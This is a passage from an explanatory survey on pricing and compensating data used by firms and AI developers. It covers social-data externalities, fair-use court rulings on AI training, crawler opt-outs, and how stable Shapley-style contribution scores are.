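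Capping the bids avoids this result but excludes the people who care most about their privacy. If people with the condition being studied ask for the most money, the study will miss many of them and underestimate how common the condition is. According to Zhang and colleagues' survey of data marketplaces, later work by Roth and Schoenebeck allows privacy costs to depend on the data in any way, but assumes that the buyer already knows how those costs are distributed across the population. *Take it or Leave it* (2012) designs a survey for a buyer who doesn't know this distribution.

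### Paying people to leave their data in a trained model

Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand that a company delete their data, even after the company has trained a model on that data. The company may then have to carry out *machine unlearning*, which removes the data's influence from the model. This takes computing time and can make the model less accurate, so the company might prefer to pay people to leave their data in place.

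*The Price of Ignorance* (Han, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice for a mobile network operator. In earlier work by Cui and Cheung, the company calculates a price from assumptions about how much users value privacy. In Han and colleagues' method, the operator doesn't need to know how much users value it. The operator announces a low price per unit of data and raises it in steps, and at each step users decide how much data to leave in the model. The operator stops when it has kept as much data as it wants.

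The privacy formula makes each further unit of data more expensive to keep in the model. For a user with nine units and a privacy parameter of 10, the amount left in the model at price p is 10 − 10/p. The user leaves nothing at $1, five units at $2 and eight at $5, but requires $10 to leave all nine. The operator's savings from avoiding unlearning limit the price it will offer.

In 5,000 simulated cases, the rising offers achieved at least 99% of the combined benefit that the operator and users would get if the operator knew everyone's preferences and set a price for each person. This is encouraging because asking people about their preferences would itself invade their privacy. But the simulations use the same formulas for privacy and accuracy as the theory, and no real users took part. In the privacy formula, each user's privacy depends only on how much of their own data they withdraw.

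## Social data: why one person's price depends on what others sell

People who withdraw their data gain little privacy if other people's data reveal the same things. A shop that knows what a customer's neighbours buy can often guess what she will buy. Economists use the term *social data* for data about one person that also help predict things about others. Supporters of the fourth view argue that a price agreed between one person and one buyer leaves out the sale's effect on everyone else.

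Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2022), in *The economics of social data*, work out how large that omission can be. Sharing data can help or harm other people. When drivers share their locations, everyone gets a better traffic map, but when shoppers share their purchases, a shop may learn how much it can charge similar people. The model includes both effects and shows when people will sell their data, for how much, and who gains.

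### The players and the order of moves

The model has N consumers, one seller and one intermediary, which could be a data broker or a large platform. Suppose the seller offers a new brand of coffee. Consumer i's willingness to pay starts at w_i dollars a kilo and falls by $1 with each kilo she buys, so at a price of p she buys w_i − p kilos.

Nobody, including the consumer, knows w_i exactly. She has a *signal*, such as her impression of a free sample, which equals w_i plus some error. Other people's signals can improve her estimate in two ways. If people have similar tastes, their signals are further evidence about hers. If their signals share an error, perhaps because they all saw a misleading advertisement, comparing the signals can reveal it.

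The game has four steps:

1. The intermediary offers each consumer a payment for her signal, and all consumers accept or refuse at the same time.
2. The intermediary offers the data to the seller for a fee.
3. The consumers receive their signals, and the intermediary passes on the data it has bought.
4. The seller sets prices, which may differ from person to person, and the consumers decide how much to buy.

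Consumers therefore agree to sell before they know what their signals will reveal, much as people accept a platform's terms when they open an account. The intermediary pays each consumer the least she will accept and charges the seller the most it will pay.

### What the data are worth to each side

Suppose the coffee costs nothing to supply, and w is $12 for half of the consumers and $8 for the other half. A seller without data earns the most by charging everyone $5, half the average willingness to pay. A seller that knows each person's w charges the first group $6 and the second $4. The table shows the average result per consumer. A consumer's surplus is what the coffee is worth to her minus what she pays.

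| Who knows w | Consumer's surplus | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $12.50 | $25 |
| The consumer only | $14.50 | $25 |
| The consumer and the seller | $13.00 | $26 |

A consumer who learns her own taste gains $2, because she buys seven kilos if she loves the coffee and three if she doesn't, instead of five either way. If the seller learns it too, the seller gains $1 and the consumer loses $1.50 of her gain, because the price rises when she wants a lot and falls when she wants little.

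The variance of w in this example is 4. The consumer therefore gains half the variance from her own learning and loses three eighths of it from the seller's learning, while the seller gains a quarter. When the data reveal w only partly, the same fractions apply to the part of the variance that the data explain.

Bergemann and colleagues set the variance of w to 1 and define G as the variance of the best estimate of w from a given set of data. G is then the share of the variation in willingness to pay that the data explain, from 0 for useless data to 1 for data that reveal w exactly. Let G(own) be the share that a consumer's own signal explains, G(others) the share that everyone else's signals explain, and G(all) the share that all the signals explain together. If everyone's data go to the seller and to all the consumers, the changes per consumer are:

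Seller's gain = G(all)/4

Consumer's change in welfare = [G(all) − G(own)]/2 − 3G(all)/8

The first part of the consumer's formula is her gain from what she learns beyond her own signal, and the second is her loss from what the seller learns. Adding the seller's gain gives a total welfare change of 3G(all)/8 − G(own)/2, so sharing raises total welfare only if G(all) is more than 4/3 of G(own). If consumers already know their own tastes, they learn nothing from one another, and sharing reduces total welfare.

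### What a consumer can demand

The payment depends on what would happen if one consumer refused while everyone else sold. In the model, she would still receive the other people's data, for reasons that the next theorem explains. She would then know everything, but the seller would have to estimate her taste from the others' signals. Compared with no sharing at all, her welfare would change by:

Data externality = [G(all) − G(own)]/2 − 3G(others)/8

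This is the effect of other people's sales on someone who sells nothing. If she sells as well, the only change is that the seller's knowledge of her taste rises from G(others) to G(all). The least she will accept is the cost of that change:

Payment = (3/8) × [G(all) − G(others)]

She therefore receives nothing for what the seller could learn about her from other people. In their 2020 slides on the model, also titled *The Economics of Social Data*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan describe consumers as "compensated for individual harm, but not for social harm". The payment makes her exactly as well off as if she had refused, so when the externality is negative, she is worse off than if nobody had shared anything, whether or not she sells.

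Subtracting the payment from the seller's fee gives the intermediary's profit per consumer:

Profit = [3G(others) − G(all)]/8

The intermediary's profit depends on how well other people's data can replace each person's own. It makes a profit if the other people's data explain more than a third of what all the data explain, and it can do so even when sharing does more harm than good.

### Ten consumers and a hundred

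Suppose everyone has the same taste for the coffee, and each signal has an independent error with a variance of 1. A set of N signals then explains N/(N + 1) of the variation: one signal explains half, two explain two thirds, and ten explain ten elevenths. The formulas give these results, in dollars:

| | 10 consumers | 100 consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Each consumer's change in welfare, before payment | −0.136 | −0.126 |
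| Payment to each consumer | 0.0034 | 0.000037 |
| Total payment to consumers | 0.034 | 0.0037 |
| Seller's fee | 2.27 | 24.75 |
| Intermediary's profit | 2.24 | 24.75 |

With 100 consumers instead of 10, the intermediary pays about a ninth as much in total. Each consumer loses 12.6 cents and receives less than a hundredth of a cent. She can't demand more because the seller can already infer almost everything about her taste from the other 99 signals.

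Sharing still creates value here. The hundred consumers lose $12.62 in total and the seller gains $24.75 from the data, so the intermediary could compensate everyone in full and keep about $12, but it doesn't need to. If the consumers' own signals are more accurate, the same trade can destroy value. With an error variance of 0.25, the consumers lose $27.53 and the seller gains $24.94. The intermediary still makes the deal, because the consumers will accept a total of about a tenth of a cent for their data.

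The formulas suggest that it would be hard to charge for each sale according to the harm it does to others. In the earlier example with an error variance of 1, a consumer who never sells loses about 10.4 cents when the first other person sells and another 2.1 cents when the second does. After the sixth sale, further sales help her very slightly, because she gains more from what she learns than she loses from what the seller learns. A charge based on the harm from one more sale would therefore be heavy for the first person to sell data and zero for the hundredth, although their data are equally informative. A price that accounted for the effect on others would have to be based on the difference between everyone selling and nobody selling, which is a choice for the whole group. This is one argument for data unions, which bargain on behalf of many producers.

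### Why the intermediary shares everything it collects

According to the model's first theorem, the intermediary earns the most by giving all the data it has collected to the seller and to every consumer, including those who refused to sell. The seller's profit rises with the accuracy of its estimates, so withholding data from the seller would reduce the fee it pays the intermediary.

A seller would want its customers to have the data so that they don't judge the coffee by its price. If the seller knew more than they did about how much they would like the coffee, they would take a high price as a sign that it was good. The seller would be tempted to raise the price to make that impression, the customers would allow for this, and the seller would end up charging something other than its most profitable price. When customers have the same data, they learn nothing new from the price, so the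 seller can avoid this problem.

The theorem assumes that the intermediary cannot promise to keep data from the seller. If it could, it might share the signals only among the consumers and charge them for the service. Bergemann and colleagues find that this arrangement would maximize total welfare and always be profitable. But the intermediary might earn more by selling the data to the seller, and they note that most platforms make their money from businesses.

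### Why the intermediary removes the names

The intermediary can also choose whether to collect signals with names attached. Without names, the seller cannot match a signal to a person, so it sets one price for all participants based on their average demand and pays less for the data. According to the second theorem, the intermediary still earns more by collecting anonymised data, because its payments to consumers fall by more than the fee it receives from the seller.

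For example, suppose that 100 consumers know their own tastes exactly, and that half of the variation in taste is common to everyone while the other half is individual. If tastes follow a normal distribution, the results are:

| | With names | Without names |
|---|---|---|
| G(all) | 1 | 0.505 |
| G(others) | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| Seller's fee | $25.00 | $12.63 |
| Total payment to consumers | $18.94 | $0.38 |
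| Intermediary's profit | $6.06 | $12.25 |

Removing the names from the data makes no difference to someone who refuses to share hers. The seller has no information specific to her, so it estimates her taste from the average of other people's signals, regardless of who gave which one. Someone who agrees to share her data, however, is harmed less if the seller cannot set a price just for her, so she accepts a smaller payment.

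Anonymity does not make the consumers any better off. With or without names, each ends up with the same welfare as someone who refuses to sell, here a loss of about 18.6 cents. The intermediary keeps the whole benefit of reducing the harm.

The second theorem assumes that consumers look alike to the seller beforehand and that the data affect only the price. More generally, Bergemann and colleagues find that the intermediary protects identities if and only if doing so raises total welfare. If consumers also differ in which version of a product suits them, the intermediary collects that information with names, because a better match benefits both the seller and consumers, but still anonymises their willingness to pay. If consumers belong to recognisable groups, such as residents of different cities, revealing each person's group is profitable when the market is large enough. The seller can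 then vary prices between groups but not within them. Bergemann and colleagues suggest this could explain why Uber and Amazon claim not to set prices for individuals, although their prices vary by place and time.

### Why total pay stops growing

In the example without names, the hundred consumers receive 37.5 cents in total, and the seller's fee is $12.63. With a million consumers, the total they receive would stay the same, but the seller's fee would rise to about $125,000.

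The third theorem applies whenever willingness to pay is the sum of a common part and an individual part, and people's errors are independent. As the number of consumers grows, the payment each one receives for anonymised data falls towards zero. The total paid to consumers never exceeds 9/8 of the combined variance of the individual part and the error. The intermediary's revenue and profit, however, grow in proportion to the number of consumers.

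Total payments stop growing because anonymised data reveal only consumers' average taste. With N consumers, one more signal changes the estimate of that average by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/N, so the N payments add up to no more than a roughly constant sum. But each new consumer is also another customer, and the seller can use what it has learned on all of them.

The result changes when the data include names and contain something unique to each person. In the example with names, half of the variation in a consumer's taste is unique to her, so other people's signals can't reveal it. Her payment stays near 19 cents even in a market of a million people. In the earlier example with identical tastes, names would make no difference, because nobody's data contain anything unique.

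These payments assume that each consumer expects everyone else to sell. If consumers might all refuse together, the intermediary can approach them one at a time and offer each a payment that she would accept even if only the people before her had agreed. It must pay the first consumer for the full harm, but it pays later ones less and less. The total payment can now grow without limit, but no faster than the logarithm of N. For the million consumers in the example without names, it would be at most about $5.60.

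### When useful sharing does not happen

The externality can also prevent a deal that would benefit everyone. Suppose 100 patients are deciding how much to spend on a therapy. Their needs are unrelated, but a scare in the news has distorted all their judgements by the same unknown amount. If that shared error has a variance of 9, a patient's own judgement explains only 10% of the variation in her need. The other patients' judgements reveal nothing about her need by themselves, but their average shows how large the error is. Once she subtracts the error from her own judgement, the data explain 99% of the variation.

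If everyone shared their data, each patient would gain about 7 cents and the seller about 25 cents per patient. But a patient who refused while the others sold would gain 44.5 cents, because she could still correct her own judgement and the seller would know nothing about her. The intermediary would therefore have to pay her about 37 cents to sell, 12 cents more than the seller would pay, so no deal takes place, even if the names are removed.

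Social data can lead to too much sharing or too little. An intermediary can buy people's signals for almost nothing when those signals can replace one another, even if sharing is harmful. If the signals are useful only in combination, each person can demand such a high price that useful sharing becomes unprofitable.

### Limits of the model

The model has only one intermediary, which sets the terms for everyone. Competition might raise the payments, but it would not necessarily solve the problem. Galperti, Liu and Perego (2024), in *Competitive Markets for Personal Data*, find that even competitive data markets can fail to maximise welfare.

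In the model, consumers also consent before they know their signals, so they judge the offer by its average effect. They cannot wait to see whether their own data are unusually sensitive and then refuse. The model therefore does not fit Alice, the patient whose asking price rose after she visited an oncologist.

In the model, data harm people only through prices, not through embarrassment, leaks or discrimination by employers or insurers. Bergemann and colleagues expect similar results whenever a buyer can use the data against the people who supplied them, but the exact fractions would change. A later paper, *Data, Competition, and Digital Platforms* (Bergemann and Bonatti, 2023), describes individual price discrimination as rare and models a platform that uses its data to choose which product to advertise to each person. Better data lead to better matches, but as more consumers join the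 platform, sellers raise their prices both on and off it, so people who never joined also pay more.

Privacy laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation give people control over their own data, but in the model everyone already has that control and the harmful sale still goes ahead. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems. If a company uses Ana's data to draw conclusions about Ben, Ana's consent is valid but does not protect Ben. That text treats the effect on others as negative, whereas in the patients' example it is positive.

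### What carries over to text and images

Bergemann and colleagues wrote about shoppers, not writers or illustrators, so applying their results to training data is an inference, and some results apply better than others.

The payment rule probably carries over best. A developer that bargains with contributors one at a time has no reason to pay any of them more than their leave-one-out value. That value is close to zero for work that other texts can replace, even if the whole collection is worth billions.

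*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) suggests that web text is often replaceable. It compares language models with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. The first model used the full collection. The second was trained without the sites that were blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, which removed 8% of the tokens. The third was trained without those sites or 1,158 news publishers. The models averaged 42.5, 42.8 and 42.6 on ten tests of general knowledge and language. Because the scores were so close, even all the publishers together could have demanded very little for their text on this measure.

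This is partly because other sites republish the same material. When Fan and colleagues removed the blocked sites, the share of documents containing a long passage that matched the *New York Times* fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%. Even if a newspaper refuses to sell its articles, copies and summaries elsewhere can supply a lot of the same information, much as other shoppers' data reveal a consumer's taste.

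Medical publishers were an exception, since adding their material late in training noticeably improved the model's factual knowledge. They resemble the consumer whose data contain something nobody else can supply, and the theory suggests they could charge for it. The general result may also be weaker for larger models, which can absorb more rare facts, and for tests that depend on recent news or good writing.

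The limit on total pay may also apply to training data. Covert, Ji and colleagues measured how an example's marginal contribution changes as the dataset grows in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning* (2024). With k other examples, the average contribution is close to c/k^α, where c and α depend on the example and α is often between 1 and 1.5. If k contributors each receive that amount, the total is roughly c × k^(1−α). This total stays constant however many people contribute if α = 1, but a hundredfold increase in contributors cuts it to a tenth if α = 1.5.

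Covert and colleagues tested small models on film reviews, photographs and physics data, so these exponents may not hold for large language models. But researchers have long described the error of large models as approaching a floor, with the gap shrinking in proportion to 1/n^λ, where n is the number of training examples and λ is positive. If so, the average marginal contribution shrinks as 1/n^(λ+1), and the sum of all marginal contributions shrinks as 1/n^λ. If λ were 0.5, quadrupling the dataset would halve the total payment.

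An illustrator who refuses to sell her pictures can still use a model trained on other people's, but she also has to compete with it. If a thousand artists with similar styles have sold their work, her refusal does little to protect her income. If she sold too, her payment would cover the small extra harm from her own sale but none of the harm from theirs, as in the coffee example.

Other parts of the model do not fit training data. The fractions 1/4 and 3/8 come from the way consumers respond to the price of coffee, so they do not measure the value of a novel. The result that revenue grows in proportion to the number of people is also specific to shoppers, because every new supplier of data is a new customer. An extra writer may improve a language model slightly but does not bring the developer another paying user.

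The theorem about anonymity does not apply to training data either. Removing a shopper's name prevents the seller from setting a price just for her, but a model can still learn an illustrator's style from her pictures after her name is removed, and the removal may make it harder for her to claim payment.

The results also depend on having many contributors who can replace one another. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models the opposite situation, in which a platform sells the work of two creators, one better than the other, along with content from an AI system trained on both. A creator who cannot cover her costs leaves and takes her training data with her, which makes the AI worse.

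If the platform pays nothing for training data, it has to keep both creators in business through sales of their work, so it sets the price of that work low enough for both to find customers. If the platform has to share its AI revenue, the weaker creator can cover her costs from her share alone. The platform then raises the price of human-made work. The weaker creator loses all her customers but keeps supplying data, although the AI is no better or cheaper. Both creators earn more and total welfare rises, but consumers are worse off.

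The weaker creator has this influence because the platform needs her data. If thousands of creators made similar work, her departure would hardly affect the AI, so the platform would have little reason to protect her sales or pay for her data.

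## The case for using training data without paying for it

People who hold the fifth view think developers should be allowed to use creators' work without paying. They argue that any price would keep some developers from using data that costs nothing to share, that a model learns from a work instead of copying it, and that finding and paying millions of people could cost more than those people would receive.

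### Why charging can be wasteful

Suppose a publisher charges $500 for its archive, and a university laboratory would gain $300 from training on it. The laboratory won't buy the archive, so the $300 benefit is lost, and nobody gains in return because another copy would have cost the publisher nothing. The same happens with every user who would gain less than the price.

The US government also made an argument about competition in a statement it filed in September 2026 in the lawsuits that authors and newspapers have brought against OpenAI. *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes its warning that "only the largest technology companies might have the capital necessary" to pay for licences. *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026) reports that the government also said paid licensing would put American AI companies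 at a disadvantage. The argument about capital applies mainly to large fees due in advance, because a royalty on revenue would cost a small developer little until it had customers.

These arguments are strongest for data that already exist. Arrow's objection about incentives still applies to new work, especially investigative journalism and textbooks, whose producers are more likely to need the income.

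### Whether learning is copying

OpenAI and Microsoft say their models "learn" from works and do not reproduce them (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Copyright protects an author's expression but not the facts and ideas in it, so anyone may read a history book and write another about the same events. An industry brief similarly argues that developers analyse the works, which are "not copied to be consumed or distributed" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

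PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) describes a filing in which OpenAI says its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. That figure covers only what the models produce. The developer needs a legal defence because it copies whole works onto its own computers before training starts.

The comparison with human readers also has limits. A reader usually buys a book or borrows one that a library bought, and no reader can answer questions from millions of people a day. The comparison therefore supports learning from lawfully obtained copies better than it supports taking the copies. It also doesn't cover everything a chatbot does. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably lawful, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably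 was not.

### The cost of finding and paying everyone

The law professor Sag (2025) argues in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* that licensing cannot supply the trillions of tokens that leading language models need. He puts the marginal contribution of any single book or post at "approximately zero". A developer can negotiate with a magazine group such as Condé Nast, because the whole collection has some value and one contract covers it, but cannot negotiate separately with tens of thousands of authors. Nobody manages the rights to most of what people write online.

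The large owners do not have enough text either. Sag and a co-author calculate that the *New York Times* would take about 316,000 years to produce the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3. Even then, the text would lack the variety a general model needs.

A collecting society for training data could spend more on administration than it had to distribute. Some people hope that such a society could pay everyone, as ASCAP does for American songwriters. ASCAP has data on which songs get played, and it saves money by not sending payments below $1 by direct deposit or $100 by cheque. Sag argues that nobody can reliably tell which works shaped a model's output, so a similar body for language models would have to divide its income equally among everyone with a claim, including people who only ever wrote social media posts. If it had $1 billion to divide among 100 million people, each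 would be due $10. If it cost $12 to identify each person, check the claim and send the money, administration alone would cost $1.2 billion.

This is a good argument against paying every person who has ever posted online. It is weaker for professional books and news, where a developer can find the owners and a publisher can license thousands of works at once. Researchers can also now trace some of a work's influence on a large model.

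Even if each work adds almost nothing to a model, the training data as a whole can be valuable, and Sag accepts that they are. The high cost of paying people one by one is a reason not to pay them that way, but it doesn't show that developers should keep the whole gain. Developers could pay a levy, for example, without anyone having to trace each work.

### Jones and Tonetti's model

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti examine who should control nonrival data in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020). In their model, firms sell different products, and each sale generates data about the customer. Data make a firm more productive:

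Y = D^η × L

Here Y is the firm's output, L is its labour, D is the data it uses, and η is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much data matter.

Suppose ten equal firms each use only their own data, and η is 0.1. If they share everything and the others' data is as useful to each firm as its own, D becomes ten times as large. Output rises by a factor of 10^0.1, or about 26%, with the same workers. The extra sales generate more data, which raises output again.

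Sharing data has two drawbacks in the model. Consumers lose privacy as more firms use their data, and a firm whose rivals have its data is more likely to lose its market to one of them. Losing the market matters a great deal to the firm but much less to society, because consumers can buy from the firm that replaces it.

If firms own the data, they hoard them. A carmaker could earn money by selling its driving records to other carmakers, but a buyer might use them to put it out of business, so it sells few. It also uses its own customers' data more than they would like, because it does not bear their loss of privacy.

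If consumers own the data, a driver has no stake in which carmaker survives. She can sell the same records to all of them, and each sale adds to her income, so she keeps selling until the next payment no longer makes up for the lost privacy. In Jones and Tonetti's numerical examples, consumer ownership comes close to the best possible outcome. It falls short partly because firms with market power pay less for data than the data are worth to society. A ban on sharing does much worse, since each firm can learn only from its own customers.

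The model supports wide use of data, but not taking them for free. In the arrangement that works well, consumers receive money for their data and can refuse to sell them. A developer that takes data without asking has no reason to consider consumers' loss of privacy. It may also keep the data from other firms, so letting it take them for free does not guarantee wide use.

Jones and Tonetti's model assumes that data are a by-product of shopping, so nobody needs to be paid to produce them. Training data such as novels and expert answers take work to produce, which strengthens the case for payment. The model also assumes that each person's privacy depends only on how her own data are used. If people's data also reveal things about others, as in the model of Bergemann and colleagues, consumer ownership might work less well than Jones and Tonetti found.

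### How American courts have treated lost licence fees

American law allows some copying without permission as *fair use*. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the work. A use is more likely to be fair if it is *transformative*, meaning that it serves a new purpose.

Owners' common argument that unpaid training costs them licence fees can be circular. If training is fair use, developers owe no fee, so a court that counts the lost fee as harm has already assumed that the use is unfair.

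In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup ruled that training language models on books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated books was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports. He assumed that a market for training licences could develop, but held that copyright law did not entitle authors to the income from it. Anthropic later settled the claims over pirated copies.

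Two days after that ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favour. He also refused to count lost licence fees, because the argument for them is circular. But he thought that a model could harm authors by flooding the market with competing books, and that this *market dilution* would often defeat a fair-use defence. Meta won because the authors had offered too little evidence of it. Chhabria also rejected the claim that having to pay would stop the technology. He wrote that if companies need the books as much as they say, they will find a way to compensate the owners. In its 2026 statement, the US government called the dilution theory "deeply flawed", because a new book in the same genre does not infringe anyone's copyright.

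In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, by contrast, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled in February 2025 that the use was not fair. Ross built a legal search engine that competed with Thomson Reuters's service, Westlaw. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos using Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points in court opinions. According to the law firm FKKS, Bibas counted the threat to Westlaw's opportunities to license data as well as to its main business.

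The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the result in September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. In *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the court found market harm because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw. Ross could have written its questions from about ten million court opinions that were free to use. The headnotes were quicker, but the court wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying".

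This was the first American appeals ruling on AI training, but Ross's system only retrieved passages from court opinions and did not generate text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed this was not a case about generative AI. The judges' different treatment of licence fees partly reflects their different findings on transformative use, for which owners generally cannot claim fees. Alsup and Chhabria both found the training highly transformative, while Bibas found that Ross's use was not transformative, so lost fees could count in that case.

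### The dispute over whether a licence market exists

The next large test is the group of cases against OpenAI in New York. In November 2026, Judge Sidney Stein was considering whether to decide the fair-use question without a trial, and he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders.

The state of the licence market matters because of an older ruling by the appeals court above him. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), scientists at an oil company had photocopied journal articles. The court counted the publishers' lost fees because a clearing house already sold licences for such copying. It avoided the circularity by counting only fees from markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. In 2006 the same court added that owners cannot claim fees for a transformative use just because they are willing to sell licences.

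The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, told Stein that "robust licensing markets" for AI training exist. If so, it is harder to argue that payment is impractical, at least for the kinds of work developers already license. The US Copyright Office concluded in a May 2025 report that some training would be fair use and some would not, and that unpaid use is harder to justify where licences are available.

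*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) replies that licences bought for access, or to avoid a lawsuit, do not prove a broader market exists. Reddit, for example, has deals with Google and OpenAI, but it does not own the copyright in its users' posts and so could not sue a developer for copying them. It can instead sell a reliable feed that saves developers from collecting the posts themselves. Some news deals likewise pay for paywalled articles and the right to show summaries in ChatGPT. The existing contracts therefore show that developers will pay for some data, but not how much of that money is for permission to train.

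### Rules and rulings in Europe

European Union law allows companies to copy works for automated analysis unless the owner has reserved the right, which for online works requires a machine-readable notice. The default price is therefore zero, but an owner can opt out and negotiate. Under Recital 106 of the EU's AI Act, developers offering general-purpose models in Europe should respect these opt-outs wherever they train, although a recital only explains a law and does not by itself create a duty. Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, contrasts the EU's position with the American government's.

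European judges have also disagreed about whether a model contains copies of the works. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, because OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics. It held that lyrics stored in a model's parameters are copies and that the exception for automated analysis does not cover them. The same month, the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs because it did not store them. That court did not decide whether the training was lawful, because Getty had dropped that claim.

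### Whether unpaid producers withdraw their work

Free use may also reduce the supply of data. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) argues that if producers remain unpaid, high-quality, varied training data will become scarcer.

Many websites have already asked AI crawlers to stay away, though crawlers can ignore these requests. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined 14,000 web domains and found that within a year, sites holding about 5% of the tokens in C4, a large public collection of web text, had asked AI crawlers not to access any of their content. Among the most actively maintained sources, the figure was 28%.

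Blocking AI crawlers can also hurt the publisher. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, estimate that large news publishers that blocked them lost 23% of total traffic and 14% of human visitors, compared with similar publishers that did not. A publisher may therefore leave its site open even if it objects to unpaid training.

The most direct evidence on how AI training affects output comes from Unsplash, a website where photographers offer pictures for free. In 2020 it released 25,000 of them as a dataset for commercial AI development. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert et al., 2024) compares the photographers whose pictures were in the dataset with others on the site. Those in the dataset left the site at a higher rate and uploaded new pictures more slowly, and professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs. None of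 them had expected payment from Unsplash, so they may have objected to the use itself. The study does not show that a fee would have kept them.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona et al., 2024) reports that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites that ChatGPT affected less. Programmers were probably asking ChatGPT instead, so paying for old answers would not necessarily bring them back to the site.

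Withdrawals have probably harmed developers little so far, judging by Fan and colleagues' experiments with models trained without the blocked sites. Developers can also keep using text they have already copied, whatever its authors do next. The greater risk is to the supply of new work and recent facts, which archived text can't replace.

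## Whether contribution scores are reliable enough to pay people by

Sag argues against licensing partly on the grounds that nobody can reliably tell which works shaped a model's output. Shapley payments require a reliable way to do this. A score that decides someone's income should stay much the same when the developer retrains the model, should not rise when the data's owner cheats, and should reflect how useful the data are. Researchers have tested scores for all three properties, mostly on small models.

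### Scores that change between training runs

Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, measured how much chance affects the scores. They valued images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, in five runs that differed only in the random seed, which fixes every random choice in training. They then compared how the five runs ranked the images. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.001 for leave-one-out values and 0.038 for Shapley values.

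Fewer than 10% of the images that ranked in the top half did so in all five runs. If the rankings were unrelated, the figure would be about 6%. Wang and Jia also plotted the scores of 20 images, five of them mislabeled, and the scores of the mislabeled images overlapped heavily with the rest.

A single image barely changes a model, so random variation between training runs can easily hide its effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) compared the predicted effects of removing single examples with the results of retraining without them. The correlation was close to zero at first, because the results varied so much from run to run, but it approached 0.9 when the averages covered hundreds of random seeds. Individual contributions are therefore real and predictable on average, but a developer that sells only one model would have to train hundreds to confirm them.

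Wang and Jia propose Banzhaf values, which make the ranking of contributors steadier. They prove that, among the rules that keep all of Shapley's conditions except efficiency, Banzhaf tolerates the largest errors in measured performance before two contributors swap places. Without efficiency, though, the amounts no longer add up to the budget. In-Run Data Shapley, by Wang, Mittal and colleagues, instead scores only the training run that produced the model. Each writer gets a definite amount, but training on the same texts in a different order might have produced a different one.

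Near-duplicate texts make rankings even less stable. *SCARV* (2026) therefore proposes pooling the scores of texts that are nearly the same.

### Scores that depend on the validation data

Even with the same training data and the same model, a change in the validation data can change everyone's score. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) tested the nearest-neighbour version of the Shapley value, with five neighbours, on a synthetic dataset with two overlapping classes and on six real datasets, which ranged from speech sounds to credit-card defaults. They added random noise only to the features of the validation examples, as a hospital might do to protect patients' privacy in its test set.

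The noise lowered the average value, bunched the values together near zero, and left fewer training examples with positive values. In trials with only two validation examples, the number of training examples with positive values fell by about 700 when both validation examples lay well inside their classes, and by about 500 and 300 in the two trials that included an example near the border between the classes. The noise shifts a validation example slightly, so its nearest neighbours change and other people's data get the credit.

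Some of this fall is expected, because Shapley values add up to the model's score, and a model scores lower on noisy questions. If everyone's value fell by the same proportion, their shares of a fixed budget would stay the same. But a contributor whose value drops below zero would be paid nothing under a scheme like the Shapley Royalty Share, which treats negative values as zero. Shen and colleagues propose a correction that rescales the values and then shifts them until the right fraction is positive. It works well on their data, but it takes its targets from the clean validation set, and a developer who had that set could use it to calculate the values directly.

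Contributors may also disagree about what the validation set should contain. A medical publisher would gain from medical questions and a newspaper from questions about current events. Sim, Xu and Low (2022) note in *Data Valuation in Machine Learning* that it may be hard to find a set that all owners accept. They list measures that need no validation set, such as how varied a dataset is or how much it reduces uncertainty about the model's parameters. But they recommend using performance on a validation set to tell helpful data from harmful data.

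### Copies and split accounts

Suppose A and B own interchangeable data. Either dataset alone is worth 100 to the developer, and so are both together, so the Shapley value gives each owner 50. If A also submits a copy under a false name, the developer sees three contributors with identical data and gives each 33.3. A collects 66.7 and B's pay falls to 33.3, although the model is no better. With ten accounts, A would collect 90.9.

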